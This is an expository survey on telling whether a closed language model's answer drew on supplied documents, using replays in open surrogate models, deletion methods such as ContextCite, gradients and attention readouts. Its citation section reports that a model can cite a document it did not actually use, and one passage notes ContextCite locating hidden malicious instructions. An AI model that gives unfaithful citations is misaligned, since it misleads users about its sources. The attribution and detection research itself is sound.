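# Detecting whether a closed model's answer relied on supplied documents, using the internals of a surrogate model

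## What it means for an answer to rely on a document

A language model that answers a question about a document can draw on the document, its training, or both. Suppose a hospital pharmacist pastes a forty-page safety report on the blood thinner warfarin into the prompt of a commercial model and asks whether patients can take the antibiotic metronidazole alongside it. The model correctly answers that the combination raises the risk of bleeding. This warning is on page 12 of the report, but it is also in textbooks and many web pages, some of which were very probably in the model's training data. The source of the answer hardly matters while the report and the textbooks agree. If the manufacturer revises its advice and they disagree, the pharmacist needs to know whether the reports influence the model's answers at all.

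Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) named this difficulty in *The Attribution Blind Spot*. When a document overlaps with a model's training data, the model can produce text matching the document from memory alone. The words are the same as if the model had relied on the document, so inspecting the answer more closely does not show which happened.

Most systems that put documents into prompts do so automatically. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search component finds passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, and the language model then writes its answer. Texts that enter the prompt this way, or because a user attached them, are the *supplied documents*. A model's *stored knowledge* (often called "parametric knowledge") is what it can state without those documents because training left it in the model's parameters. Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing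 for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, use the example of Air Canada to show why an answer's source matters. The airline's chatbot misinformed a customer about claiming a bereavement fare after travelling, and a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable. Boer and colleagues argue that knowing where the chatbot's answers came from would have helped the airline, since it could then have checked them against its official policy.

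How much anyone can find out depends on who has the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Some developers publish them, and anyone with the hardware can then run such an *open-weights* model and record every intermediate step of its computation. A *closed model* is available only through an interface that returns text and sometimes the probabilities of the words in it. An outsider who wants to study a closed model's internals has to use a *surrogate*, an open-weights model that processes the same prompt, documents and recorded answer, and whose internals stand in for the closed model's. The obvious worry is that the surrogate is a different model. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) call this the surrogate problem in *Surrogate Fidelity*, and ask when measurements on open models justify claims about a closed one.

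### What there is to read inside a model

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It then predicts one token at a time, adding each to the text before predicting the next.

Every token position carries a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. It starts as a fixed code for the token, and each of the model's layers (a few dozen, typically) adds something to it. This running sum is the *residual stream*. Chlenski and colleagues write the state after layer $l$ as

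$$h^{(l)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\right),$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the code for the token, $a^{(k)}$ is what the attention part of layer $k$ adds and $m^{(k)}$ is what its feed-forward part adds. The vector at one layer and one position is a *hidden state*.

The attention part consists of several *attention heads*. At position $t$ a head computes a query vector $q_t$, and for position $t$ and every position before it a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then compares the query with each key and mixes the values accordingly:

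$$\alpha_{ti} = \operatorname{softmax}_{i \le t}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \bar{o}_t = \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{ti}\, v_i .$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and the softmax turns the comparisons into positive numbers that add up to 1. These numbers $\alpha_{ti}$ are the *attention weights*. The model computes them afresh for every prompt, unlike the weights that a developer publishes, which are fixed during training. A head with a large attention weight on a word in the document is usually said to be reading that word.

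The *feed-forward layer* (also MLP, for multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position without looking at any other. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, build a whole method on the consequence. If the remaining operations work on one position at a time, attention is the only way for information to get from one position to another, and whatever an answer owes to a document must have passed through some attention head. (Hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with a different mechanism called a state-space layer, have a second route.)

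Comparing the contributions of the feed-forward layers and attention does not cleanly separate stored knowledge from knowledge in the documents, because recalling stored knowledge also requires attention. To recall a capital city, for example, the model uses attention to bring the country's name from the question to the position where it writes the answer. Boer and colleagues summarise earlier work in which knowledge from the prompt and knowledge from the weights pass through largely separate attention circuits. Both are then present in the residual stream, where the stronger signal determines the answer without erasing the weaker one.

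At the last position, the model computes a score for each token $t$ in its vocabulary. This score is the *logit* $z \cdot u_t$, where $z$ is the final hidden state and $u_t$ is a fixed vector for that token. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the logarithms of these probabilities are the *token log-probabilities*, $\log P(t) = z \cdot u_t - C$, where $C$ is the same for all tokens. A token with probability 0.99 has a log-probability of about −0.01, and one with probability 0.01 has about −4.6. The log-probability of an entire answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it.

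### Four senses of reliance

"The answer relied on the document" can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

A document *supports* an answer if it states or implies what the answer says. Support depends only on the two texts, so a careful reader can check it without knowing which model, if any, wrote the answer.

*Reach* concerns what is visible in the answer. Xu and colleagues define an input as reaching the output if the output copies or transforms the input's content, or if that content determines a decision, selection, computed value, format or quantity in the output. They study calls to language models inside open-source programs, where the inputs are whatever the program fills in, such as a user's query, a retrieved document or a conversation history. Between 12 and 14% of these inputs did not reach the output.

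*Counterfactual dependence* compares the actual answer with one that the model never gave. Without the document, the closed model would have answered differently, or the same answer would have been less likely. For an answer $y$, a question $q$ and a document $d$, a natural measure is

$$\log P(y \mid q, d) - \log P(y \mid q),$$

with both probabilities taken from the closed model. A clearly positive value means that the document made the answer more likely.

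*Internal use* means that information from the document contributed to the closed model's computation of the answer. Boer and colleagues use the term *contributive attribution* for a similar idea, but they ask which source was dominant, which assumes that one was.

The four can differ even in a very small example. Suppose the supplied document is the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", the question asks for the capital of France, and the model answers "Paris". The document supports the answer, and an annotator who sees the word in both places would almost certainly say that it reaches the answer too. But any competent model would still answer "Paris" without the document. Perhaps the probability would fall from 0.999 to 0.998 (invented numbers, but the order of magnitude is plausible), so the counterfactual dependence is negligible.

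Whether the model used the document internally is still an open question. An attention head may have copied "Paris" from the document, even though the model would have recalled the same word from its weights if the document had been missing. Or the model may have recalled the capital from its weights without using the document at all. The text is the same in both cases, and the deletion test may well give the same result. Philosophers of causation call the first case preemption, where a backup cause makes the actual cause look dispensable. Preemption is the main reason counterfactual dependence and internal use need separate names.

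Suppose the document now says "Lyon is the capital of France", and the model answers "Paris; the document is wrong to name Lyon". The document does not support this answer, but it clearly influences it, since the second half would not exist without the document. If the model answers only "Paris", the answer shows no visible sign of the document. In that case the document probably made the answer less likely, because its false sentence favoured Lyon. Whether overruling a document counts as using it depends partly on how "using" is defined. Under the definition above it does count, because information from the document took part in the computation, so a detector that equates use with agreement will get this case wrong.

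Deletion can also hide reliance when documents overlap. Suppose the model has not stored the name of a village mayor, but two retrieved passages both contain it. Deleting either passage leaves the answer unchanged because the other still supplies the name, so a test that removes one passage at a time would show no reliance on either. Xu and colleagues list such duplicated content among the standard failures of removal methods. Deletion can also suggest reliance where there is none. Removing a long document shortens the prompt and shifts the position of everything after it, and the answer may change for that reason alone. Replacing the document with irrelevant text of the same length and shape makes a fairer comparison than deleting it.

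Which of the four senses matters depends on the purpose. If the pharmacist only wants to check one answer against the report, support is enough. Xu and colleagues want to know where untrusted text has gone inside a program, so they need reach, because a decision derived from a document has to carry the document's label even if the model was certain of the decision. Someone who plans to correct the documents and expects the answers to change accordingly needs counterfactual dependence. A surrogate's attention and hidden states look most like evidence of internal use, which nobody can observe in a closed model.

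### Why the model's own citations do not settle it

Many RAG systems prompt the model to cite its sources as it writes, but a citation does not prove that the model used the cited document. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) separates *correctness*, where the cited document backs the claim, from *faithfulness*, where the model used the document to construct the claim. In the terms above, a correct citation establishes support and a faithful one requires internal use. If a model recalls a drug interaction from training and then cites a report that happens to confirm it, the citation is correct but unfaithful.

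They also looked at how one open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, decides to cite. A typical prompt contains the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", asks for the capital of Uganda, and instructs the model to cite the document only if it used it. Van Dort and Heuss ran each question twice, once with the supporting document and once with an irrelevant one of matching structure. Then they copied individual internal states from one run into the other and measured how far the model's preference moved between opening a citation bracket and ending the sentence with a full stop. (The technique is *activation patching*.)

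Much of the decision to cite depended on a simple match between the question and the document. Early layers marked the word "Uganda" in the question as one that had already occurred in the document. The question was identical in both runs, but swapping the internal state at that one word was enough to restore or break the citation. The state at the answer token was not among the most decisive, although one would expect the signal there if citing followed from using the document. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing may rely on a shallow heuristic that runs in parallel with answering.

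This result comes from one small model answering short factual questions with a single sentence template, so it is weak evidence about how a much larger commercial model cites. The same model also cited poorly in a harder test, where questions needed several documents and it cited exactly the right set in about one case in a thousand. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that a correct citation alone does not establish where an answer came from, since a model can produce correct citations by matching names.

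### What an outsider can see

Since the closed model's internals are out of reach, the evidence depends on what else the outsider has.

| The outsider has | What the outsider can check on the closed model |
|---|---|
| The answer only | None of the four senses, as there is no document to compare |
| The answer and the full prompt with its documents | Support and reach; a surrogate also needs at least this much |
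| The same, with log-probabilities | How confident the closed model was, and whether a surrogate assigns similar probabilities |
| Permission to ask again with altered documents | Counterfactual dependence, in finer steps if log-probabilities are available |

A person in the first row may not know that documents are involved. *Open Schrödinger's Closed Box* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAG-ID, a set of attacks that detect from outside whether a service uses retrieval, with up to 99.97% accuracy. The attacks don't identify where any particular answer came from.

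The log-probabilities in the third row have become scarce. Chlenski and colleagues left the Claude and GPT-5 families out of their study because neither exposed any to end users. However, users in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, did obtain log-probabilities from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. The requests they posted had turned off reasoning, the intermediate text that many models write before they answer. Requests that also asked for the runner-up tokens often returned a server error, and which requests failed changed during the thread.

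OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as it stood in November 2026, tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from every request unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the family, and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so they presumably return log-probabilities when reasoning is off, though OpenAI does not say so outright. Anthropic offers an interface for software written for OpenAI's models, but *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability fields as "Ignored", meaning that the request succeeds but returns no probabilities. The interface also does not return the text of Claude's reasoning, so a surrogate would lack whatever Claude wrote between reading the documents and answering, which may be a good deal.

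Google announced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Later, in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that two preview models were rejecting requests that had worked until that day. Another developer, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug or a decision, and was told that it was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. Forum posts are weak evidence of company policy, but these show that an audit built on log-probabilities can stop working from one day to the next.

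As a result, the evidence on closed models comes from older models than those now in use. The only closed models Chlenski and colleagues could include were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, all well behind the companies' best models of late 2026. For the newest models, an outsider usually has only the answer's text, the documents and perhaps permission to ask the model again.

### How researchers score a detector

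A detector of document use can wrongly judge a used document unused (a *miss*) or an unused document used (a *false attribution*). With "used" as the positive class, *precision* is the share of "used" verdicts that are right, so false attributions lower it. *Recall* is the share of used documents that the detector finds, so misses lower it. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and *Macro-F1* is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the "used" and "unused" classes. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen used document higher than a randomly chosen unused one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

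The choice of measure matters when one class is rare. Suppose 13% of inputs go unused, about the share that fails to reach the output in Xu and colleagues' collection. A detector that labels every input "used" has a precision of 0.87, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.93 for the positive class. Its F1 for the unused class is 0, so its Macro-F1 is only about 0.47.

Results from hallucination detection also need careful reading, because those detectors count the *unsupported* answer as the positive case. A recall of 0.8 there means that the detector caught four in five unsupported answers. It does not directly measure how many supported answers the detector recognised. Swapping the classes (and reversing the scores) leaves AUROC and Macro-F1 unchanged but changes precision and recall. Even with the labels swapped, the detector still tests whether the documents support the answer, not whether the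 model used them. If the model recalls "Paris" from its weights while the right document is in the prompt, its answer is supported, so a perfect hallucination detector would not flag it, but a perfect detector of internal use would show that the document played no part.

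## Replaying the answer in an open model and removing documents

Nearly every surrogate method starts with a *replay*. The outsider runs the surrogate over the recorded prompt, documents and answer, without generating new text, and measures how the surrogate processes them.

### How a replay works

The outsider first saves the exact text of the prompt, including the documents, and of the closed model's answer. The surrogate's tokenizer splits this text into prompt tokens $x_1, \dots, x_P$ and answer tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and the outsider notes which positions belong to each document and which to the answer. The surrogate processes $x_1, \dots, x_P, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}$ in a single forward pass. At position $P$ it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the outsider looks up the probability of $y_1$. The next position gives the probability of $y_2$, and so on to the end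 of the answer.

The surrogate may well give a higher probability to a different word than the one in the closed model's answer. Suppose the answer begins with "Yes", but the surrogate gives "No" a probability of 0.7 and "Yes" a probability of 0.2. The outsider records 0.2, and the surrogate continues from "Yes". Fixing the tokens in advance like this is called *teacher forcing*. If the surrogate generated its own text, it might produce a different answer, and its internals would then explain that answer instead of the closed model's. Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, add that small changes to a prompt can greatly change freely generated text, which makes comparisons between prompts noisy.

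A single replay yields probabilities, attention weights and hidden states. The simplest methods need only the probabilities.

### What the recording can leave out

The surrogate should be given everything the closed model was given, but an outsider often can't arrange that. Many applications put instructions that the user never sees (a *system prompt*) before the user's message. Suppose the pharmacist's software supplier has put a table of common drug interactions there. The closed model may take its warning about warfarin from the table, but the surrogate is given only the safety report, so the replay will probably attribute the warning to the report. A web search can cause the same false attribution. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) note in *ContextCite* that assistants like ChatGPT retrieve information automatically behind the scenes, and an outsider can't include a page they never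 saw in the replay.

Hidden reasoning complicates the replay whether or not the outsider has access to it. If the closed model worked through a dosage calculation before answering, a surrogate without those steps has to get from the report to the final number directly, and may assign the number a low probability even with the report in the prompt. The report then appears to matter less than it did. If the outsider does have the reasoning and includes it in the replay, it may contain quotations from the report, and the surrogate can copy the answer from them even after the report is deleted. It isn't clear whether the replay is better with or without the reasoning. Xu and colleagues ran all their models with reasoning switched off, so their results don't help to decide.

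The two models also differ in smaller matters of format. Chat models mark the beginning and end of each message with special tokens, following a *chat template* that varies between model families. The outsider has to use the surrogate's template, since the surrogate wasn't trained on the closed model's. The models also split the answer into tokens differently, so "Metronidazole" might be three tokens for the closed model and five for the surrogate. Both can still assign a probability to the whole word, but their token probabilities can't be matched one to one.

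### The likelihood difference

The simplest measurement takes two replays, one with the documents in the prompt and one without. Write $p_S$ for the surrogate's probabilities. The difference is

$$\Delta = \log p_S(y \mid q, d) - \log p_S(y \mid q) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \left[\log p_S(y_t \mid q, d, y_{<t}) - \log p_S(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})\right],$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before $y_t$. This is the measure of counterfactual dependence from the previous section, with the surrogate's probabilities in place of the closed model's.

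In the village mayor example, suppose a council newsletter in the prompt names the mayor as Elena Moretti. The surrogate's tokenizer splits the answer "Elena Moretti." into four tokens. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Probability with the newsletter | Probability without it | Difference in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | 0.80 | 0.002 | 5.99 |
| Mor | 0.95 | 0.004 | 5.47 |
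| etti | 0.99 | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Whole answer | | | 12.71 |

The newsletter makes the answer about 330,000 times more likely under the surrogate. Nearly all of that increase comes from the first two tokens. Once the answer contains "Mor", the surrogate can predict "etti" fairly well from the patterns of Italian surnames, and the probability of the full stop doesn't depend on the newsletter.

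The same thing happens on a larger scale in long answers. If the mayor's name comes up again three sentences later, the surrogate can copy it from the first mention, so the second mention hardly depends on the newsletter. Averaging may also hide a difference of 12.71, which comes to only about 0.32 per token in a forty-token answer whose other tokens don't change. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore score one statement at a time, using the probability of its tokens given the documents, the question and the answer up to that point.

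The difference can be positive even if the document does not contain the answer. A newsletter full of Italian names would make "Elena" somewhat more likely even if it never mentioned the mayor. The second replay measures what the surrogate knows by itself, so if the closed model had learned the mayor's name in training and the surrogate had not, $\Delta$ would be large even though the closed model could have answered without the newsletter. Chlenski and colleagues set out to measure how often removal has similar effects in two models.

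### From one document to many

With several documents the outsider usually wants to know which ones mattered. *Leave-one-out removal* deletes them one at a time. For a set of documents $D$, the score of document $d_i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \log p_S(y \mid q, D) - \log p_S(y \mid q, D \setminus \{d_i\}).$$

Ten documents need eleven replays, one with the full set and one for each deletion. Scoring every sentence of a long report takes hundreds.

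ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, deletes text at random instead. It divides the documents into $d$ sources, usually sentences, and writes each deletion as a vector $v$ of zeros and ones, where a zero means the source is missing. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It draws $n$ such vectors at random, with every subset of the sources equally likely, so that about half the sources are missing each time.
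2. For each vector it computes $f(v)$, the probability of the original answer given the remaining sources.
3. It converts the probability to $g(v) = \log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)}$. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, which suits a straight-line fit badly, whereas $g$ can take any value.
4. It fits a linear model by choosing a constant $b$ and one weight $w_j$ per source to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(g(v_i) - b - \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j v_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|.$$

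Each source's weight is its score. The last term penalises every non-zero weight (statisticians call this the *lasso*), so most sources get a weight of exactly zero. Without this penalty, the fit could not determine the scores whenever there are fewer deletions than sources, because many different sets of weights would match the data perfectly. In one example, Llama-3-8B had answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and 32 deletions were enough to fit the weights. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of deleting both was about the sum of their separate effects.

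The approach works because a typical statement depends on few sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it at least halved or doubled the statement's probability, and they usually found only a handful. They tested ContextCite on answers from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, analysing each answer with the model that generated it. On two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries, deleting the sentences ContextCite ranked highest lowered the answer's probability at least as much as deleting those ranked highest by other methods, including leave-one-out removal and attention weights. In a separate test, they hid malicious instructions in the documents, and ContextCite ranked the instruction first more than 95% of the time.

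Random deletion works less well on long documents. *Focus-LIME* (2026) describes how it uses most of its runs on thousands of irrelevant tokens until noise drowns out the signal, and *TracLLM* (2025) also found ContextCite's results suboptimal on long prompts. One remedy is to use the results of earlier deletions to choose later ones. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) keep a running estimate of each sentence's contribution and its uncertainty. They draw a plausible set of contributions from that estimate, keep only the sentences whose drawn contribution is positive, measure the answer's average log-probability, and update the estimate. They tested the method on questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose answers combine facts from several documents, using Llama-3.1-8B both to produce the answers and to attribute them, with a limit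 of 40 runs. Deleting the top-ranked sentence lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.521, compared with 0.429 for ContextCite.

Pan and colleagues point out that their method could also run on a closed model if the interface returns log-probabilities. The interface would also have to score the original answer under each altered prompt, because log-probabilities for a newly generated answer are not enough. An open surrogate always allows this scoring.

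A straight-line fit also assumes that each source contributes separately. This assumption fails when two documents answer the question only together, for example when one gives the mayor's constituency and the other gives the election result. *ProxySPEX* fits decision trees instead of a line, so it can find such combinations. An earlier version of the approach needed tens of thousands of model runs.

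### Attribution for answers that another model wrote

In all the removal results so far, the model used to explain an answer was the one that wrote it. Picov and Goru applied document removal to answers from a closed model, GPT-4o mini. They queried it only once per question and did everything else with an open eight-billion-parameter Qwen model.

RoPE-LIME masks random parts of the prompt and measures how much the surrogate's predictions for the fixed answer differ from those it makes with the full prompt. It then fits a linear model, as ContextCite does, but gives more weight to masked prompts that resemble the original. A prompt at distance $d$ gets the weight $e^{-d^2/\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the median distance in the sample. The weight is 0.37 at the median distance and about 0.02 at twice that distance. RoPE-LIME measures distance between vectors that encode each token's position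 as a rotation (*rotary positional embedding*, hence the name), which is meant to keep the distance stable when masking shifts the rest of the text.

Picov and Goru compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE, an older method that sends every altered prompt to the closed model itself. For 50 questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, they marked by hand the five words in each question that they considered most influential. RoPE-LIME, which uses a surrogate, scored higher than gSMILE on both F1 (0.51 against 0.37) and AUROC (0.56 against 0.43), but its AUROC was still close to guessing. The questions came without documents, and the words marked by hand may not be the ones that influenced GPT-4o mini.

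A second test, on 418 HotpotQA examples, comes closer to document use. It scored the methods against sentences that annotators had marked as supporting the answer, so it measured support. With two or three candidate sentences, RoPE-LIME had an AUROC of 0.89 and leave-one-out removal had 0.77. With nine to eleven, they had 0.62 and 0.50. The comparison slightly favors RoPE-LIME, because Picov and Goru report the best of several settings for each group, chosen on the same examples. They don't specify which model wrote the answers in this test.

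For the question of whether an answer relied on the documents at all, RoPE-LIME has a more basic problem. Its final scores are

$$a_i = \frac{|\beta_i|}{\sum_j |\beta_j|},$$

where $\beta_i$ is the fitted coefficient of part $i$. They always add up to 1. Coefficients of 2, 1 and 1 give scores of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and so do coefficients of 0.002, 0.001 and 0.001. The scores can rank the documents, but they can't show that none of them mattered. An outsider who wants to know that should keep the unnormalised effects, or the plain likelihood difference.

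*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) trains a small surrogate network of 181 million parameters on outputs collected from the model under study, instead of replaying the answer in an open model. The network gives each pairing of prompt sentences and answer sentences an *energy*, a single number that should be low when the two belong together. It learns from real pairs and false ones, such as an answer from another model or a piece of an answer to a different prompt.

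A second network, ESCI, then learns to select the prompt sentences responsible for a target sentence in the answer. Training favors a selection that has low energy together with the target sentence while the remaining sentences have high energy, and a penalty keeps the selection short. Collecting the training data takes 20,000 queries to the model under study, but explaining an answer afterward takes no further queries.

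Rezaee and colleagues tested the selections with prompts that listed facts about a person and asked for a biography. They ran the model again with only the selected facts, then with only the unselected ones, and measured how strongly each new biography implied the target sentence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The selected facts scored 0.62 and the unselected facts 0.51 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for Gemma-2-9B. Randomly chosen facts scored lower than the unselected ones. The selections are therefore informative about what these two models depend on, though Llama's gap of 0.11 is modest. Rezaee and colleagues attribute this partly to stored knowledge, since a model can write a plausible biography without the facts.

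Matching the words of the facts against the answer, which requires no training, did worse than ESCI on that measure, with gaps of 0.06 and 0.18. But when Rezaee and colleagues measured the probability of the original sentence instead of the meaning of a new one, word matching had a gap of 0.73 for both models, while ESCI had gaps of only 0.12 and 0.20. An outsider should probably try word matching before training anything.

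Rezaee and colleagues treated two open models, Llama and Gemma, as closed. GPT-4o mini was the only closed model whose answers they explained, and their main evidence for those explanations is agreement with other language models. In 75% of cases, ESCI's first choice was among the sentences that Gemini 2.5 Flash rated highest. This agreement does not establish that GPT-4o mini depended on the sentences ESCI chose. The prompts were also ordinary user questions, without supplied documents.

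### Duplicated content

Leave-one-out removal misses an answer's reliance on a fact that two documents share, as with the two passages naming the mayor. With the numbers from the table above, deleting either passage would leave the answer's log-probability at −0.39, and deleting both would lower it to −13.10. Xu and colleagues prove that when any one of several interchangeable copies is enough for the answer, removal has an effect only if it includes every copy.

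They also tested how much this matters with four small open models that each read their own outputs. They built 400 sets of prompts around a value that the output should repeat, appended zero, one or two extra copies of the value, and added an unrelated passage as a distractor. They kept only the sets in which the output contained the value every time, so that the value had certainly reached the output, and checked whether each method scored the original value above the distractor. Leave-one-out removal had an AUROC between 92.9 and 96.6 (out of 100) without extra copies, and between 54.0 and 68.8 with two.

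Random removal works better when documents are duplicated because it sometimes deletes every copy. If each of three copies has a 50% chance of being removed, all three are missing in one draw out of eight, or about four draws in 32. On average, the best linear fit gives each copy a quarter of the full effect, and the lasso penalty shrinks that further. ContextCite's AUROC in this test ranged from 64.9 to 90.4, depending on the model.

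An outsider can reduce the problem by grouping passages that state the same fact and deleting them together. This works for newsletters, but it is harder when the copies are paraphrases, when the question itself reveals the answer, or when the recorded reasoning quotes the document. If the surrogate has stored the fact in its weights, changing the prompt cannot remove it.

### Confident answers

Gradients offer a cheaper alternative to deletion. A *gradient* measures how quickly the answer's log-probability changes when the vectors that encode the document change very slightly, and one backward calculation through the surrogate gives it for all the documents at once. It shrinks, however, as the surrogate becomes confident. If $p$ is the probability of the recorded token and $z$ its logit, then

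$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p.$$

A small push on the logit has half its full effect on the log-probability at $p = 0.5$, a hundredth at $p = 0.99$, and a ten-thousandth at $p = 0.9999$. A document can change the probabilities only by changing the logits, and Xu and colleagues show that its whole gradient is therefore at most $\sqrt{2}\,(1 - p)$ times a factor for how strongly the document moves the logits. A document can thus have almost no gradient because it made the model nearly certain of the answer.

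Their proof of this uses a toy model with two possible outputs. The document contributes a number $u$, and the logits are $20u$ for "Yes" and 0 for "No". At $u = 1$, the probability of "Yes" is almost 1, and its gradient with respect to $u$ is about 0.00000004. At $u = -1$, the probability of "No" is almost 1. The document therefore determines the answer, even though small changes in $u$ around 1 have almost no effect on the output.

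The *Fisher signal* has the same weakness. It measures how much small changes to the document would alter the surrogate's whole distribution over next tokens, not only the probability of the recorded one. When one token has nearly all the probability, the distribution hardly changes either. This was the case for about one in five outputs of Qwen3-8B, where all other tokens together had less than 1% of the probability.

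Xu and colleagues sorted inputs from real programs by each model's confidence in its output and examined the most confident fifth. The reference was a panel of language models' judgments of reach, and each model again took its own outputs as input. The ranges cover the four models.

| Method | AUROC with two extra copies | AUROC on the most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out removal | 54.0–68.8 | 84.2–88.9 |
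| ContextCite | 64.9–90.4 | 89.4–90.2 |
| Replacing the text with an alternative | 88.3–91.8 | 87.3–90.1 |
| Fisher signal, summed over 32 tokens | 62.6–73.7 | 62.5–75.3 |
| Fisher signal, next token only | 41.7–56.7 | 49.2–65.0 |

The Fisher signal does badly in both tests, while Xu and colleagues' attention-based method stays above 90 in both. Removal works quite well on confident answers because deleting a document is a large change, and if the document determined the answer, the answer's probability drops sharply without it. Removal fails when the surrogate is confident both with and without the document, as with "Paris" in the earlier example. If the probability is at least $m$ in both replays, the log-probabilities differ by at most $(1 - m)/m$, which is about 0.01 for $m = 0.99$.

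Replacing a document instead of deleting it can also miss reliance, because the replacement may lead to the same answer. For example, replacing the pharmacist's report with one about a different antibiotic that also raises the risk of bleeding would leave the answer as yes. Among Qwen3-8B's most confident outputs, Xu and colleagues found 84 inputs that affected the output even though the first replacement didn't change it and a different one did. Leave-one-out removal detected 46% of these inputs and ContextCite 62%, so trying several replacements is worth the extra runs.

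When a surrogate processes a closed model's answer, the confidence in all these formulas is the surrogate's. The closed model may have assigned a high probability to a token that the surrogate considers unlikely, and the gradient is then not small. The surrogate can also assign a high probability to a token that the closed model considered unlikely. An outsider can check for this because the replay gives the surrogate's probability for every token of the answer. Where those probabilities are close to 1, a small gradient is not evidence that the closed model didn't use the document.

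## Reading the surrogate's attention

Gradients shrink on confident answers because they depend on the surrogate's output probabilities. Attention weights avoid this problem because the surrogate computes them inside its layers, before it assigns a probability to any answer token. One replay gives the weights of every head at every position, but so many weights are hard to interpret. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, and each gives every document at least a little attention. Sightline, by Xu and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt so far to work out which attention weights correlate with use of a document.

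### From attention weights to a verdict

The surrogate predicts each answer token at the position just before it. Sightline therefore looks at the attention paid from the last token of the prompt and from every answer token except the final one. If a document occupies the set of positions $S$, a head's *attention mass* on it from position $t$ is

$$m_t(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ti},$$

which is simply the fraction of the head's attention that goes to the document. For an answer of $n$ tokens, Sightline condenses these fractions into three numbers per head:

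$$\bar m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} m_t(S), \qquad \hat m = \max_t m_t(S), \qquad \frac{\bar m}{\pi}.$$

The first is the mean and the second is the peak. In the third, $\pi$ is the head's mean attention to the whole prompt, so the ratio is the document's share of that attention. Xu and colleagues exclude the first token from $\pi$ because many heads attend to it regardless of what it is.

For the earlier answer "Elena Moretti.", suppose a head's attention mass on the council newsletter is 0.50, 0.30, 0.02 and 0.02 at the four positions. The mean is 0.21 and the peak is 0.50. If the head gives 0.70 of its attention to the prompt on average, the newsletter's share of that attention is 0.30. In a forty-token answer whose other positions also have a mass of 0.02, the mean would fall to about 0.04 but the peak would still be 0.50, so the peak can show strong attention to a document at a single position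 even in a long answer.

Sightline then takes the logarithm of each number, after adding $10^{-7}$ so that the logarithm is always defined. On this scale, a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1, so small differences between heads that barely attend to a document aren't lost. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, so three numbers per head make 3,456 *features*, the inputs to the readout.

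The readout is a logistic regression. It rescales each feature by its mean and spread in the training data, multiplies it by a learned weight, and adds everything up:

$$z = \sum_{j=1}^{3456} w_j\, \tilde\phi_j + b.$$

A high $z$ means "used". Xu and colleagues learned the weights from examples that a panel of language models had labelled for reach. The training set had 4,781 examples, not many for 3,456 weights, so the fit also penalises large weights. They chose the cut-off for $z$ on separate examples, to maximise Macro-F1. (A different cut-off can limit the rate of misses.)

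In one of their examples, a program put a user's query and a delimiter (a marker that separates parts of a prompt) into the same prompt. The model attended to both when it replied with a short decision, but only the query determined that decision. The readout correctly reflected this, scoring the query +5.7 and the delimiter −6.7.

### Why attention is the place to look

Attention is the only route from a document to the answer in an ordinary transformer, and Xu and colleagues prove a quantitative version of this for very small changes, which is what "to first order" means. Let $x_s$ be the (normalised) hidden state that a head receives at a document position $s$, and let $o_t$ be what the head adds at a later position $t$. Then

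$$\frac{\partial o_t}{\partial x_s} = \alpha_{ts}\, W_O\left(W_V + \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,(v_s - \bar o_t)\, q_t^\top W_K\right).$$

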